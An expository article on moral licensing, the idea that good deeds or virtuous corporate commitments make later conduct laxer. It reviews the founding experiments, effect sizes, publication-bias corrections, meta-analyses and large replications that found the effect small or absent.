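# Moral Licensing by Virtuous Commitments in Organizations

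## What moral licensing claims

Moral licensing is the hypothesis in social psychology that a good deed, a good record or even a stated good intention can make people laxer about what they do next. In 2009 the psychologists Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked participants in an American university laboratory to decide, as the manager of a factory, how often to run filters against toxic gases. The manager had agreed with other manufacturers to run them 60% of the time, and the filters cost the factory money but benefited everybody else. Participants who had just written a short story about their own good traits chose to run the filters less than those who had written about something neutral. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated the exercise with 150 students in the Netherlands and then with 940 Americans online, but found no such difference (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing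 Effect*, 2014).

Managers often work under virtuous commitments. Companies run charity programs, publish ethics codes and sign pledges, and some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have written a mission into their corporate structure. Moral licensing is the possibility that such commitments make the people in charge less careful. The commitments might instead make them more careful, or change nothing.

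Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, gave the definition that later researchers built on. They wrote that past good deeds free people to do things that they "would otherwise avoid for fear of feeling or appearing immoral." The word "otherwise" makes this a causal claim, so the later conduct has to be worse than it would have been without the good deed. A company that gives to charity and then cheats its customers has not shown licensing, since it may have been cheating them all along. Licensed conduct also doesn't have to be wicked. If a manager would have run the filters 70% of the time, but runs them 65% of the time because he feels good about himself, that is licensing even if he still does more than he promised. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, therefore count both doing more of something bad,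 such as cheating, and doing less of something good, such as giving.

Organizational researchers sometimes use the term more loosely. *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* reviews research on employees who break rules for their employer's benefit, and applies the term to those who feel proud or entitled afterwards and then misbehave in other ways. Their "good deed" is itself a wrong that they see as a service to the firm. Much of the evidence is also correlational, and a correlation between entitlement and misconduct does not show how the same employees would have behaved otherwise.

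### The standard experiment

Researchers test for moral licensing in the laboratory by randomly assigning participants to do something good or something neutral, then giving everyone the same choice. If those who did good make less ethical choices on average, by more than chance would explain, the good deed is the likely cause.

Monin and Miller set the pattern for this research in 2001 with a study that Merritt and colleagues describe. Participants played an employer choosing one of five candidates for a consulting job. For some participants, the best candidate was Black and the other four were White, and nearly everyone picked the Black candidate. For the control group, all five were White, so participants had no chance to show a lack of prejudice. Participants then read about a small-town police chief hiring a deputy for a force whose White officers were hostile to Black colleagues, and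 said whether the job would suit a Black person better, a White person better, or both equally. Those who had picked the Black consultant leaned further towards a White deputy than the control group did.

Later researchers introduced the initial good deed in different ways. Some had participants actually do one, while others asked them to remember one, imagine one or say what they intended to do.

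Many researchers have left out the neutral group and compared people who recalled a good deed with people who recalled a bad one. Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, call these "donut" designs because the middle is missing. People may try to make up for a bad deed, which psychologists call compensation or moral cleansing. So if the good-deed group gives less to charity than the bad-deed group, the design cannot show whether the first group is slacking or the second is making amends.

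This misleads in practice. In the online study in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, participants said how much of a possible $10 bonus they would give away. People who had written about their bad traits offered more than people who had written about their good ones. With only those two groups, the result would have looked like licensing. But the study also had a neutral group, and the good-trait group did not differ detectably from it. The difference arose because the bad-trait group offered more than the neutral group.

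Comparisons between companies can mislead in the same way. Firms that have recently had a scandal may be behaving unusually well, which would make a firm with a good record look lax beside them even if its record had no effect on its conduct.

The experiment can also produce the opposite effect, moral consistency, in which a prior good act makes later conduct better. This has long seemed plausible because people like to act in line with what they have done before, and they infer what sort of person they are from their own behavior. Much of the evidence comes from research on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request prepares the ground for a larger one. Ferguson and colleagues cite a 1979 study in which people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood than people who had not been asked to help. A company's good works could therefore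 plausibly make its staff behave better or worse, and a theory of licensing has to explain when to expect each effect.

### Reading the numbers

Researchers report the result of such an experiment as an effect size, usually written d. Where higher scores mean better conduct, the calculation is

d = (average of the neutral group − average of the good-deed group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. A positive d indicates licensing, a negative d indicates consistency, and a d of zero indicates no difference. A related measure, g, corrects for small samples, which tend to inflate d.

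Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, pooled 91 comparisons and found an average d of 0.31. In the online version of the factory scenario, answers had a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 to 1.75 points on a scale where each point stood for 10% of the time, so an effect of 0.31 would mean running the filters for about five percentage points less of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who did the good deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of this size would matter across a large workforce but would be a poor guide to what any one manager will do.

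The confidence interval around an effect size shows how rough the estimate is. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. The original factory experiment found a d of 0.59, but it had only about 15 people in each group, and the interval ran from −0.12 to 1.30. Those data are compatible with a very large licensing effect, no effect, or a slight consistency effect. The pooled estimate of 0.31 has a much narrower interval, from 0.23 to 0.38.

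A narrow confidence interval can still miss the true effect, because it accounts for chance variation in the collected studies but not for unpublished ones. Suppose that licensing does not exist and 40 teams test for it. By chance, about two will get a statistically significant result, one pointing to licensing and one to consistency. If journals publish the licensing result and the other teams leave theirs unpublished, readers will see what looks like good evidence for an effect that does not exist. If the effect is real but small, selective publication exaggerates it, because a small study reaches significance only when it happens to overestimate the effect. Averaging the published studies does not remove this publication bias.

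Licensing research was highly vulnerable to publication bias. Blanken and colleagues calculated that a study would need 165 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. The studies they had collected had, on average, a 28% chance. They also drew a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. Without bias, large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides. Among the 57 published results, small studies with weak or negative findings were scarce, and a standard correction estimated that 21 were missing. The clearest sign of bias was that published studies had an average d of 0.43, compared with 0.11 for unpublished ones. A decade later, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, found a similar gap in a larger collection, with averages of 0.26 for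 published studies and 0.02 for unpublished ones.

Their collection also gives some idea of how much the missing neutral groups may have mattered. Studies with a neutral control averaged 0.14, while studies with a bad-deed control averaged 0.26. We would expect a difference in this direction if compensation were inflating the second figure, but it is small enough to be chance, so it would be wrong to attribute most of the effect to the donut designs. The replication results are a more serious problem. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reports that 73% of the original findings in its random sample showed licensing, compared with 8% of the replications.

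### The commitments at issue

An organization can bind itself to a moral aim, or say that it does, in several ways.

- A corporate social responsibility (CSR) program is company activity that aims to benefit people other than the owners beyond what the law requires, such as paid volunteering or gifts to schools.
- A pledge is a public promise about future conduct, for instance to cut emissions by a certain year.
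- An ethics code lays down rules for a company's own staff, and the company usually does the policing.
- A charter states what the organization is for. Some charters are legal founding documents, and others are published statements with little or no legal force.
- A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance a stated public benefit with shareholders' interests.
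- A trust, in this setting, holds shares or voting rights for the sake of a purpose, and can give people without a financial stake a say in who runs the company.

These are very different things for one psychological theory to cover. Gifts and volunteering are deeds, while pledges, most codes and many charters are promises. Benefit-corporation status and trusts are constraints, called mission locks when they serve to stop owners or managers from abandoning the company's purpose. A constraint that works will improve conduct however the people under it feel about themselves, so any licensing would have to show up as a reduction in that improvement.

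The laboratory evidence covers the list unevenly. Of the 119 effect sizes that Rotella and colleagues sorted by type of initial act, 42 came from actual behavior, 30 from recalled behavior, and only five from stated intentions, the closest type to a pledge. Being subject to a legal constraint was not one of the types. They also excluded studies in which people were licensed by someone else's good deeds, which is the usual situation in a company, where founders write the charter and an employee who never met them makes the doubtful decision years later. Applying the theory to firms therefore requires assuming that moral standing passes from the organization to the people in it, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

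### Hypocrisy, image-making and risk compensation

Suppose that the factory manager signs a clean-air pledge in public and a month later switches the filters off. Licensing is one explanation. The pledge made him feel that he had done his part, or think that others would feel he had. On one version of the theory, he earned moral credits that offset the later act, and on another, he gained credentials that make the act look less bad. In both versions, a change in his sense of his moral standing made him more willing to switch the filters off. At least three other explanations don't require such a change.

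The manager may simply be a hypocrite. Hypocrisy is a gap between what people profess and what they do, and that gap can exist without the profession causing it. If he would have switched the filters off anyway, the pledge did not license his behavior. Similarly, a gap between a company's noble mission statement and its shabby behavior shows only that the company fell short of its words, although critics often treat it as conclusive.

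The signer may also have planned the misconduct from the start and signed the pledge as cover. In this kind of cynical image-making, the good deed comes first, as it does in licensing, but the planned misconduct is the reason for the good deed. What psychologists call strategic credentialing blurs the distinction, because it involves doing or claiming good in advance of something doubtful that one expects to do. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants knew that they would have to choose between a Black and a White job applicant a day later. When the White applicant was better qualified, participants called more of a set of ambiguous acts racist, presumably to feel or appear more sensitive before making an awkward choice. Someone who wants to feel better is seeking a real license, whereas someone who only wants to fool the public already feels free to act. Random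 assignment deals with much of this problem in the laboratory, where participants do not choose their good deed and usually do not know what will follow, but companies choose their own commitments, often with a fair idea of what is coming.

Risk compensation also differs from moral licensing. It means taking more risk because a safeguard is in place, regardless of how virtuous one feels. A manager who has installed a good backup filter may run the main one less because he believes, perhaps correctly, that less gas will now escape when it is off. The two ideas are easily confused, as they are in research on the rebound effect, in which people who invest in energy efficiency sometimes use more energy than expected. *Rationalizing Inconsistent Consumer Behavior*, an article on how green acts can lead to less green ones, notes that researchers have offered moral licensing as a psychological explanation.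 But insulation also makes it cheaper to keep a house warm, which is enough reason to turn up the heating.

In principle, one can distinguish moral licensing from risk compensation by separating the manager's good deed from the gain in safety. If a regulator forces the factory to install the backup filter, the manager has done nothing virtuous, and any new carelessness looks like risk compensation. If he instead gives money to a hospital, the air is no safer, so risk compensation cannot explain why he then switches the filters off.

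## How a good deed could loosen the next choice

Suppose a factory manager has spent years campaigning for clean air and now wants to save money by running his filters less. He might think that this is bad for the neighbors but that he has done enough good to be allowed it, in which case he is drawing on moral credits. Or he might rely on moral credentials, thinking that someone with his record obviously cares about clean air, so cutting back must be a sensible business decision.

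### Credits and credentials

Merritt and colleagues compare moral credits to money in a bank account. Good deeds are deposits and wrongs are withdrawals, so a person with a healthy balance feels free to do something wrong, though the balance does not make the act any less wrong. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) compare this to buying a carbon offset before doing something that harms the environment, which compensates for the harm without making the act itself less harmful.

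Moral credentials change how an act looks. When an act could have more than one motive, a good record makes the more respectable one seem more likely. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, restaurants with dress codes were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke the code if they had already turned away a White couple for the same reason. The first refusal presumably made the staff confident that the second would look like enforcing a rule rather than racism.

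The later conduct may have been no more than enforcing a rule, which is awkward for the definition of moral licensing, since that conduct is supposed to be less moral. Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, accepted that credentials let well-meaning people speak their minds without fear of being misunderstood, but also let bigots act on their prejudice. An experimenter who sees only the answers cannot easily tell which has happened.

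In theory, the two accounts make different predictions. Under the credits account, people with a good record should judge the later act as harshly as anyone else but feel more comfortable doing it. They should also feel worse about themselves afterwards, because they have used up some of their credit. Under the credentials account, they should judge the act less harshly and keep their self-image intact.

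Credentials should also work best for ambiguous acts. A manager with a record of promoting women can tell himself that he passed over a particular woman because of her sales figures, but no record will make embezzlement look like something else. Credits could in principle offset even embezzlement, if a person had enough of them.

It is less clear whether the good deed has to be in the same domain as the later act. Credentials should work mainly within a domain, because a history of fair hiring bears on whether a doubtful hiring decision was racist but not on whether an expense claim was honest. Merritt and colleagues describe research from around the 2008 American presidential election in which supporters of Barack Obama were more likely to call a police job better suited to a White person if they first had a chance to endorse him. Endorsing John Kerry, a White Democrat, had no such effect.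 This difference fits the credentials explanation, since only the Obama endorsement had anything to do with race.

If moral credits work like money, people should be able to spend them in any domain. But Blanken and colleagues point out that people often keep their money in separate mental accounts. Someone who gets a refund for a delayed flight, for example, may spend it on a luxurious dinner during the same trip. If people treat moral credits this way, the credits account also predicts more licensing within a domain, so comparing licensing within and across domains can't distinguish the two accounts. In their meta-analysis, they found no evidence that the domain made a difference.

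Credits should run out, but people can use credentials any number of times, as long as each new act is ambiguous enough. Managers whose company charter gave them credits could therefore excuse only a limited amount of misconduct before having to do more good, whereas those whose charter gave them credentials could rely on it for every borderline decision for decades. This is an inference from the theory, as the founding experiments did not involve charters.

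Merritt and colleagues thought in 2010 that most of the existing data fit both accounts, and that both processes probably occur, sometimes together. They may be right, but having two accounts makes licensing harder to refute, because a result that contradicts one will often fit the other.

### The founding experiments

The findings below are given as originally reported. Xiao and colleagues report failed replications of the story-writing experiment, the green-shopping experiment, and Monin and Miller's second study. They also report that other researchers found a much smaller effect when they repeated Monin and Miller's first study.

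In their first study, Monin and Miller approached 202 Princeton students on campus with an anonymous two-page survey. Sixty students judged whether five crude claims about "most women" were right or wrong, such as "most women are not really smart". Another 59 judged the same claims about "some women", which are harder to reject, and 81 saw no claims. Everyone then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to negotiate with builders, and rated whether the job would suit a man or a woman better. The scale ran from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored a man.

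The students rejected 4.15 of the "most" claims on average, compared with 2.49 of the "some" claims. Men in the "most" group then averaged 5.1 on the job question, compared with 4.4 in the "some" group and 4.6 among men who had seen no claims. Rejecting the sexist claims seems to have made the men more willing to favor a man for the job.

Women, however, averaged 4.3 or 4.4 in every group. Monin and Miller had not expected this, and suggested that the claims had insulted the women instead of making them feel secure. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the data. To test whether merely reading crude claims had made the men more sexist, they asked another 39 men to rate how ambiguous the claims were, without accepting or rejecting them, and found that reading them had no effect.

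In their second study, 132 participants chose which of five candidates to hire as a consultant. The star candidate was a Black man for some, a White woman for others, and a White man for the control group. Participants then answered either the question about the police job or the one about the cement job. Those whose star candidate was a Black man or a woman averaged 4.8, compared with 4.4 for the control group, and the effect was similar for race and sex. Without the 22 participants who had not picked the star candidate, the averages were 4.9 and 4.3.

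Even the licensed group was therefore less than one point away from having no preference. The "good deed" was also weak evidence of fairness, since a prejudiced employer might well choose the best candidate too. Monin and Miller acknowledged this, and compared it to companies that advertise a few minority hires as proof that they are fair. They also considered whether participants were just evening things out by favoring a man after choosing a woman. If so, the control group, which had chosen a man, should have leaned towards a woman for the cement job, but it did not.

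A third study tested whether the license depends on an audience. Some participants did the hiring task for one experimenter and then answered the police question for a second, who supposedly knew nothing about the first task. They averaged 4.8, close to the 4.9 average of participants who dealt with one experimenter throughout. The control group averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials partly reassure people about themselves. But the study had only 30 participants in three groups, and Merritt and colleagues note that people acting in private may still imagine what others would think if they knew.

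In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), which also contains the factory experiment, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin proposed an explanation closer to moral credits, in which people balance their sense of moral worth against what they give up to do good. Iliev told LiveScience (*Saints & Sinners Both Find Moral Balance*) that people could not function if they put all their time and money into good works, so they have to make trade-offs.

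In the first experiment, participants wrote a story about themselves using words for good traits, words for bad traits, or neutral words, and could then give money to charity. Those who used the good words gave one fifth as much as those who used the bad ones, but part of that gap may have come from guilt in the bad-word group. The neutral group's average donation fell between the other two, so only the difference between the neutral and good-word groups can count as licensing.

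In the second experiment, which Merritt and colleagues describe, some participants wrote about themselves and others about someone they knew. When the story was about someone else, donations did not depend on whether it used words for good or bad traits. This suggests that participants' view of themselves mattered, not just the moral vocabulary. But this experiment, unlike the first, had no neutral group for comparison, so it could not show whether a flattering story reduced giving.

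In Mazar and Zhong's *Do green products make us better people?* (2010), participants shopped from a selection of either mostly green or mostly conventional products. Those who had shopped from the green selection were then more likely to give answers they knew to be wrong in order to win money, and they took more of the experimenter's money than they had won. Merely looking at green products, however, made people more generous than looking at conventional ones. Merritt and colleagues treat the cheating as a likely case of credits, since buying an efficient light bulb is little evidence of whether someone is honest.

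### Good deeds as evidence about oneself

*Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, offers a reason people might keep a moral balance even when nobody else is checking, which the bank-account metaphor leaves unexplained. In their model, people care about what sort of person they are but are not sure of it. They may know their motives when they act, but later they remember what they did better than why they did it. They therefore judge their character from their past acts, as a stranger would, and this gives them a reason to choose acts that will reflect well on them later. Economists call this self-signaling, and a survey of research on self-image by Bénabou and Henkel places moral licensing and moral cleansing among its effects.

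Some evidence suggests that self-image is involved. Merritt and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Khan and Dhar in which people who had imagined doing volunteer work rated themselves as more compassionate and helpful, and were then more likely to choose a luxury, such as designer jeans, over something practical. The change in self-ratings statistically accounted for the change in choices, but this is suggestive at best because the experimenters did not assign the self-ratings at random.

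A simplified version of the model needs only a few symbols. Suppose that people are either caring or indifferent, and that the factory manager thinks he is caring with probability p. A caring person does a certain good act with probability h, and an indifferent person does it with a lower probability l. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, the manager's confidence after doing the act is

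p₊ = ph ÷ [ph + (1 − p)l]

and his confidence after refusing is

p₋ = p(1 − h) ÷ [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − l)]

The difference between them, D = p₊ − p₋, is how much of his self-image depends on the choice. Let s be the value he puts on being certain he is caring, and c the cost of the act minus any direct satisfaction he gets from it. He does the act if sD is greater than c.

As an invented example, suppose h is 0.8, l is 0.4, s is 10 and c is 3. Doing the act then doubles the odds that the manager is caring, and refusing cuts them to a third. If he starts out 80% confident that he is caring (odds of 4 to 1), doing the act would raise his confidence to 89%, and refusing would lower it to 57%. The difference of about 0.32 is worth 3.2 to him, which is more than c, so he does it.

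Now suppose he has already done one such deed, so he starts out 89% confident. Doing another would raise his confidence only to 94%, and refusing would still leave him at 73%. The difference is now worth 2.1, which is less than the cost, so he refuses. The first deed has licensed the refusal because further evidence is worth less to someone already confident.

The model shares features with both credits and credentials. A good record softens the conclusion the manager draws from a refusal, as credentials would. But the refusal still counts against him, so the license runs out. Once his confidence falls to 73%, the difference between acting and refusing is worth 3.7, and he goes back to doing good.

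The model also implies that a good deed gives no license if everyone would have done it. When h and l are equal, D is zero, and the manager learns nothing about himself from fitting a filter that the law requires in every factory. Similarly, if prejudiced people would also pick the outstanding candidate in Monin and Miller's hiring task, doing so is poor evidence of fairness and should not reassure anyone who reasons correctly. Explaining the original result therefore requires an extra assumption, which may well be true, that people read too much into their own good deeds.

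The illustration also takes h and l as given. Bénabou and Tirole instead work out how each type would behave, allowing that an indifferent person may do good to think better of himself later. The more often indifferent people do this, the weaker a good deed is as evidence that someone cares.

### When the same model predicts consistency

The manager in the illustration began with a high opinion of himself. Another manager might begin only 20% confident that he is caring. One good deed would raise this to 33%, and a refusal would lower it to 8%. The difference is worth 2.6 to him, which is less than the cost, so he refuses. If someone first talks him into one good deed, he starts the next choice at 33%. Another good deed would then raise his confidence to 50%, and a refusal would lower it to 14%. This difference is worth 3.6 to him, which is more than the cost, so he does the deed.

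| Initial confidence | Earlier good deed | Confidence at the time of the choice | After acting | After refusing | Value of the difference | Choice at a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 80% | 89% | 57% | 3.2 | Acts |
| 80% | Yes | 89% | 94% | 73% | 2.1 | Refuses |
| 20% | No | 20% | 33% | 8% | 2.6 | Refuses |
| 20% | Yes | 33% | 50% | 14% | 3.6 | Acts |

The cost, the value of self-image and the strength of the evidence are the same in every row. The first manager already thinks well of himself, so one more deed adds little to his self-image. The second had nearly decided he was not a decent person. The first deed leaves him unsure, so the next choice matters more to him. With these numbers, a good deed weakens the self-image motive for anyone who starts above about 46% and strengthens it for anyone who starts below.

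The model can also predict no effect. Someone who is 99% sure that he is caring has almost nothing at stake before or after a good deed, so he refuses both times. If the act costs 5, everybody refuses, and if it costs 1, both managers in the table do it regardless of what they did earlier.

A researcher who could decide after seeing the results how confident people had been in their own morality, and how much they gave up to do the good deed, could therefore explain licensing, consistency or no effect. A theory can predict different outcomes in different circumstances, but its supporters have to say in advance which circumstances lead to which outcome. They could measure people's confidence in their own morality before the experiment, predict who will do less and who will do more, and only then assign the good deed at random.

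Psychologists have proposed several such conditions. Monin and Miller started from the foot-in-the-door effect. Refusing a large favor after granting a small one would cast doubt on the first act by making the person look like a fair-weather friend. In their own experiments, they argued, the first act instead determined how the second was interpreted. They therefore predicted that a good record would constrain people if the second act were unmistakably prejudiced. This prediction is falsifiable, but their three studies did not test it.

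Other proposals concern how people think about what they have done. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* links consistency to thinking abstractly about one's values, and licensing to thinking concretely about one's accomplishments. Effron and his co-author suggest that licensing is most likely when people see a good deed as evidence that they are not immoral, but not as evidence that morality is central to who they are. Sachdeva told National Geographic, in *Our moral thermostat*, that people with higher standards are less likely to excuse their own lapses. She added that good deeds such as recycling stop licensing once they become a habit, because they no longer feel like a sacrifice.

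These ideas are plausible, but they do not always fit the founding experiments. Blanken and colleagues discuss Conway and Peetz's proposal that recalling good actions leads to licensing while recalling good traits leads to consistency. But Sachdeva and colleagues had participants write about traits and reported licensing. Blanken and colleagues compared the two kinds of study in their meta-analysis and found no evidence that the distinction mattered, although they warned that firm conclusions about such conditions would require many more participants.

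*Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* also reports that many experiments found that a proposed condition changed the effect of a good deed, but almost none found significant licensing under one condition and significant consistency under the other. A difference between conditions does not show that both effects exist, because the good deed may change behavior in one condition and have no effect in the other.

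## What replications and corrected meta-analyses found

The theory can accommodate licensing, consistency or no effect, so only data can show whether good deeds usually make people behave worse. Psychologists have published five meta-analyses of the laboratory experiments since 2015. The early ones put the average effect at just over 0.3. Later ones, which included more studies or corrected for missing studies, put it between zero and about 0.2. Other researchers have repeated individual experiments with far more participants, and most found no licensing.

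### Errors in the early averages

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017) pooled 106 effects and found an average of 0.32, close to the 0.31 that Blanken and colleagues had found two years earlier. They argued that publication bias could not explain this, because it would take 4,531 unpublished null results to make the average statistically insignificant. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, pointed out that this calculation assumes the missing results average zero. If licensing does not exist and journals mostly publish results that happen to favor it, the unpublished results will average below zero, and far fewer of them would cancel the published ones.

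Kuper and Bott also compared the two datasets entry by entry. Most shared entries matched, but some errors were large. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered Mazar and Zhong's experiment on green shopping and cheating twice, with effects of 3.2 and 3.5, when the correct figure was about 0.5. The original article had mislabeled its standard errors as standard deviations. With about 40 people per group, a standard error is roughly a sixth of the standard deviation, so dividing by it made the effect look six times too big. Blanken and colleagues had entered one study's consistency effect of −0.41 as a licensing effect of 0.41. Both teams had reversed the sign of results from *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, which Blanken had co-written.

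After fixing these errors, removing duplicates and combining results from the same participants, Kuper and Bott had 76 independent effects with an average of 0.27, so the mistakes had inflated the average only a little. The corrections mattered more for Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch's claim that licensing reverses in South-East Asia, because only one study from that region remained in the cleaned data.

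### Two ways to correct for missing studies

Kuper and Bott then estimated what the average would have been without publication bias, using two methods that make different assumptions.

PET-PEESE, short for "precision-effect test" and "precision-effect estimate with standard errors", relies on the relationship between a study's result and its precision. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the chance error in a result. For two groups of n people each and a small effect, it is roughly √(2 ÷ n). As in a funnel plot, unusually large effects among the small studies suggest publication bias. PET fits a straight line to the results, giving the more precise studies more weight:

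d = b₀ + b₁ × SE + error

Here b₁ measures how much the effects grow as studies become less precise, and b₀ is the predicted result of a study so large that its standard error is zero. Such a study would have no lucky error for a journal to select, so b₀ serves as the corrected effect. If b₀ differs significantly from zero, researchers switch to PEESE, which uses the squared standard error and is less biased when there is a real effect:

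d = b₀ + b₁ × SE² + error

For the 76 licensing effects, b₁ was 1.36, significantly above zero, and b₀ was −0.05 (95% interval −0.26 to 0.16). The line predicts a reported effect of about 0.38 in a study with 20 people per group and about 0.04 in one with 500. Since b₀ was not significantly different from zero, Kuper and Bott kept the PET estimate.

Small studies can have larger effects simply because researchers who know that an experiment produces a big effect can reasonably run it with fewer people. Kuper and Bott doubted that this explained the pattern, because nobody could reliably predict which licensing experiments would produce big effects. They also noted that the effect shrank when researchers repeated the same experiment with a much larger sample. Their reading of the evidence seems right to me only if we also accept that PET-PEESE sometimes overcorrects, as it does in simulations,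 so the estimate of −0.05 may be too low.

The selection model that Kuper and Bott used instead describes how results get into a collection. It has three unknowns: the true average effect μ, the spread of true effects between studies τ, and λ, the chance that a non-significant result appears, relative to a significant one. Let P be the chance that a study of a given size comes out significantly in favor of licensing. The likelihood of seeing a particular result d is then

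L = w × f(d) ÷ [P + λ(1 − P)]

where w is 1 if the result is significant and λ if it is not, and f is a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ² + SE². A computer searches for the values of μ, τ and λ that make the whole set of results most likely.

Suppose that researchers run 100 studies, of which 20 find significant licensing, and that λ is 0.25. All 20 significant results appear, but only 20 of the other 80 do. Half of the visible studies then show significant licensing, compared with a fifth of all the studies run. The model uses the surplus of significant results to estimate the average effect that would have produced it.

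This method gave a corrected effect of 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29. Kuper and Bott suspected that even this was too high. The method assumed that journals favor results below the usual threshold of p = 0.05, but some licensing researchers had counted p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 as support, or had used more lenient one-sided tests. When Kuper and Bott moved the threshold to allow for this, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower. They tried this only after seeing that their two methods gave different results, so the lower estimate is only suggestive.

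The difference between the two methods' estimates came mostly from North American studies, for which PET-PEESE gave −0.13 and the selection model gave 0.31. For European studies, they gave 0.10 and 0.11. Across the whole dataset, effects from 0.06 to 0.16 fall within both methods' intervals. Kuper and Bott claimed that the average effect is very small, but not that it is exactly zero.

### Casting a wider net

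Ferguson and colleagues noted that both early meta-analyses included only experiments whose authors had predicted licensing. They would have excluded a similar experiment if its authors had expected consistency, and this selection favored licensing. Correcting for unpublished studies does not fix the omission of published ones.

Ferguson and colleagues therefore included experiments regardless of what the researchers had expected to find, but required a control group that had not done, recalled or imagined a good deed of its own. The average of 217 effects, from more than 31,000 participants, was 0.04, not significantly different from zero. But that average combines two kinds of research with opposite results. Foot-in-the-door studies averaged −0.44, a fairly strong consistency effect, while the other 176 effects averaged 0.11, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.17. The 0.11 figure is more useful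 for licensing because the overall average depends mostly on how many studies of each kind researchers ran.

The effect also depended on which behavior was measured afterwards. It averaged 0.25 for bad behavior, such as cheating or discrimination. For good behavior, such as giving to charity, the average was close to zero when foot-in-the-door studies were excluded. If this difference is real, a good deed is more likely to make people less restrained about behaving badly than to make them less generous, and companies have more reason to worry about misconduct than about smaller donations. However, the median experiment on bad behavior had only 80 participants, and the 0.25 average is not corrected for missing studies.

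The theory also did not predict where licensing would appear. According to one version of the credits account, a good deed should not license a blatant wrong in the same domain, because people would feel like hypocrites. Ferguson and colleagues found 22 effects that they judged to fit this description, and those averaged 0.25 in favor of licensing. The 132 effects from conditions where the account did predict licensing averaged −0.03. Their test was crude, since they treated every bad act as blatant, including favoring a White candidate for the police job, which Monin and Miller had designed to be excusable.

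Rotella and colleagues pooled 155 effects a year later and found a larger average of 0.21. They had included studies that compared good deeds with bad ones. Among studies with neutral controls, the average was close to the one Ferguson and colleagues found. After correction for publication bias, the overall estimate fell to −0.02.

### How many people a test needs

These averages determine how large an experiment has to be. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d with the usual two-sided test, each group needs about

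n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people. A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gets 80% of studies past that point. Because d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

The median experiment that Ferguson and colleagues collected had 84 participants, or 42 per group if it had two equal groups. The last column of the table gives the chance that such an experiment would detect each effect.

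| True effect | Source of the estimate | People per group for 80% power | Total | Chance of detection with 42 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | Blanken and colleagues | about 165 | about 330 | 29% |
| 0.18 | Kuper and Bott, selection model | about 485 | about 970 | 13% |
| 0.11 | Ferguson and colleagues, outside foot-in-the-door studies | about 1,300 | about 2,600 | 8% |

Kuper and Bott recommend a total sample of at least 766 to detect an effect of 0.18. This is lower than the figure in the table because they assume a one-sided test, which can detect only licensing.

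With 42 people per group, a result is significant only if the observed effect is at least 0.43. If the true effect is 0.11, every significant licensing result from an experiment of that size overstates it by a factor of about four or more. A failed replication with 100 people per group can cast doubt on an original effect of 0.6, but it provides little evidence about whether a small effect exists, because testing for one requires many more participants.

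### Repeating the original experiments

The story-writing task has replicated poorly. Blanken and colleagues reported failures in 2014. Ferguson and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Aquino and colleagues in which people who wrote about their moral traits then behaved better than people who wrote about neutral ones. The same sort of task has thus produced licensing, no effect and consistency. Rotella and colleagues found that 22 effects from writing tasks averaged 0.01, even before correcting for publication bias.

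The green-shopping result has also failed to replicate. Urban, Bahník and Kohlová (2019) tried to replicate it three times, sometimes following the original very closely, and found that people who had chosen green products were no more likely to cheat. Their studies had 1,274 participants in all, compared with 81 in the original experiment on cheating.

The best evidence that licensing exists comes from Many Labs 3, a 2016 project in which many research teams repeated well-known psychology experiments. One was Monin and Miller's first study, in which participants judged sexist claims and then said whether a job would suit a man or a woman better. The replication had more than 3,000 participants, enough to detect an effect as small as 0.11. The teams found an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.87 among men in the original. If the groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval ran from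 roughly 0.07 to 0.21, which excludes zero. With an effect of 0.14, a randomly chosen person from the licensed group would show a stronger preference for a man than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54% of the time.

The teams also found a similar effect in men and women, whereas Monin and Miller had found it only in men. The comparison group judged milder claims about "some women", so it was not strictly neutral. People who had just agreed with a stereotype may have been more careful not to sound sexist afterwards, so part of the 0.14 could be compensation.

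Xiao and colleagues repeated Monin and Miller's second study, in which participants first chose a consultant from five candidates. The replication was a registered report, which means reviewers accepted the methods before the team collected data, so a null result could not prevent publication. The team analyzed data from 932 Americans recruited online, but the main comparison used only 585 of them because the team had added two conditions and excluded some answers.

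The original effect was 0.44. In the replication, choosing a Black consultant had almost no effect on whether participants thought a police job would suit a White person better (d = 0.08, interval −0.14 to 0.30). Choosing a woman made participants less inclined to favor a man for the cement job (d = −0.38, interval −0.61 to −0.14), which is moral consistency.

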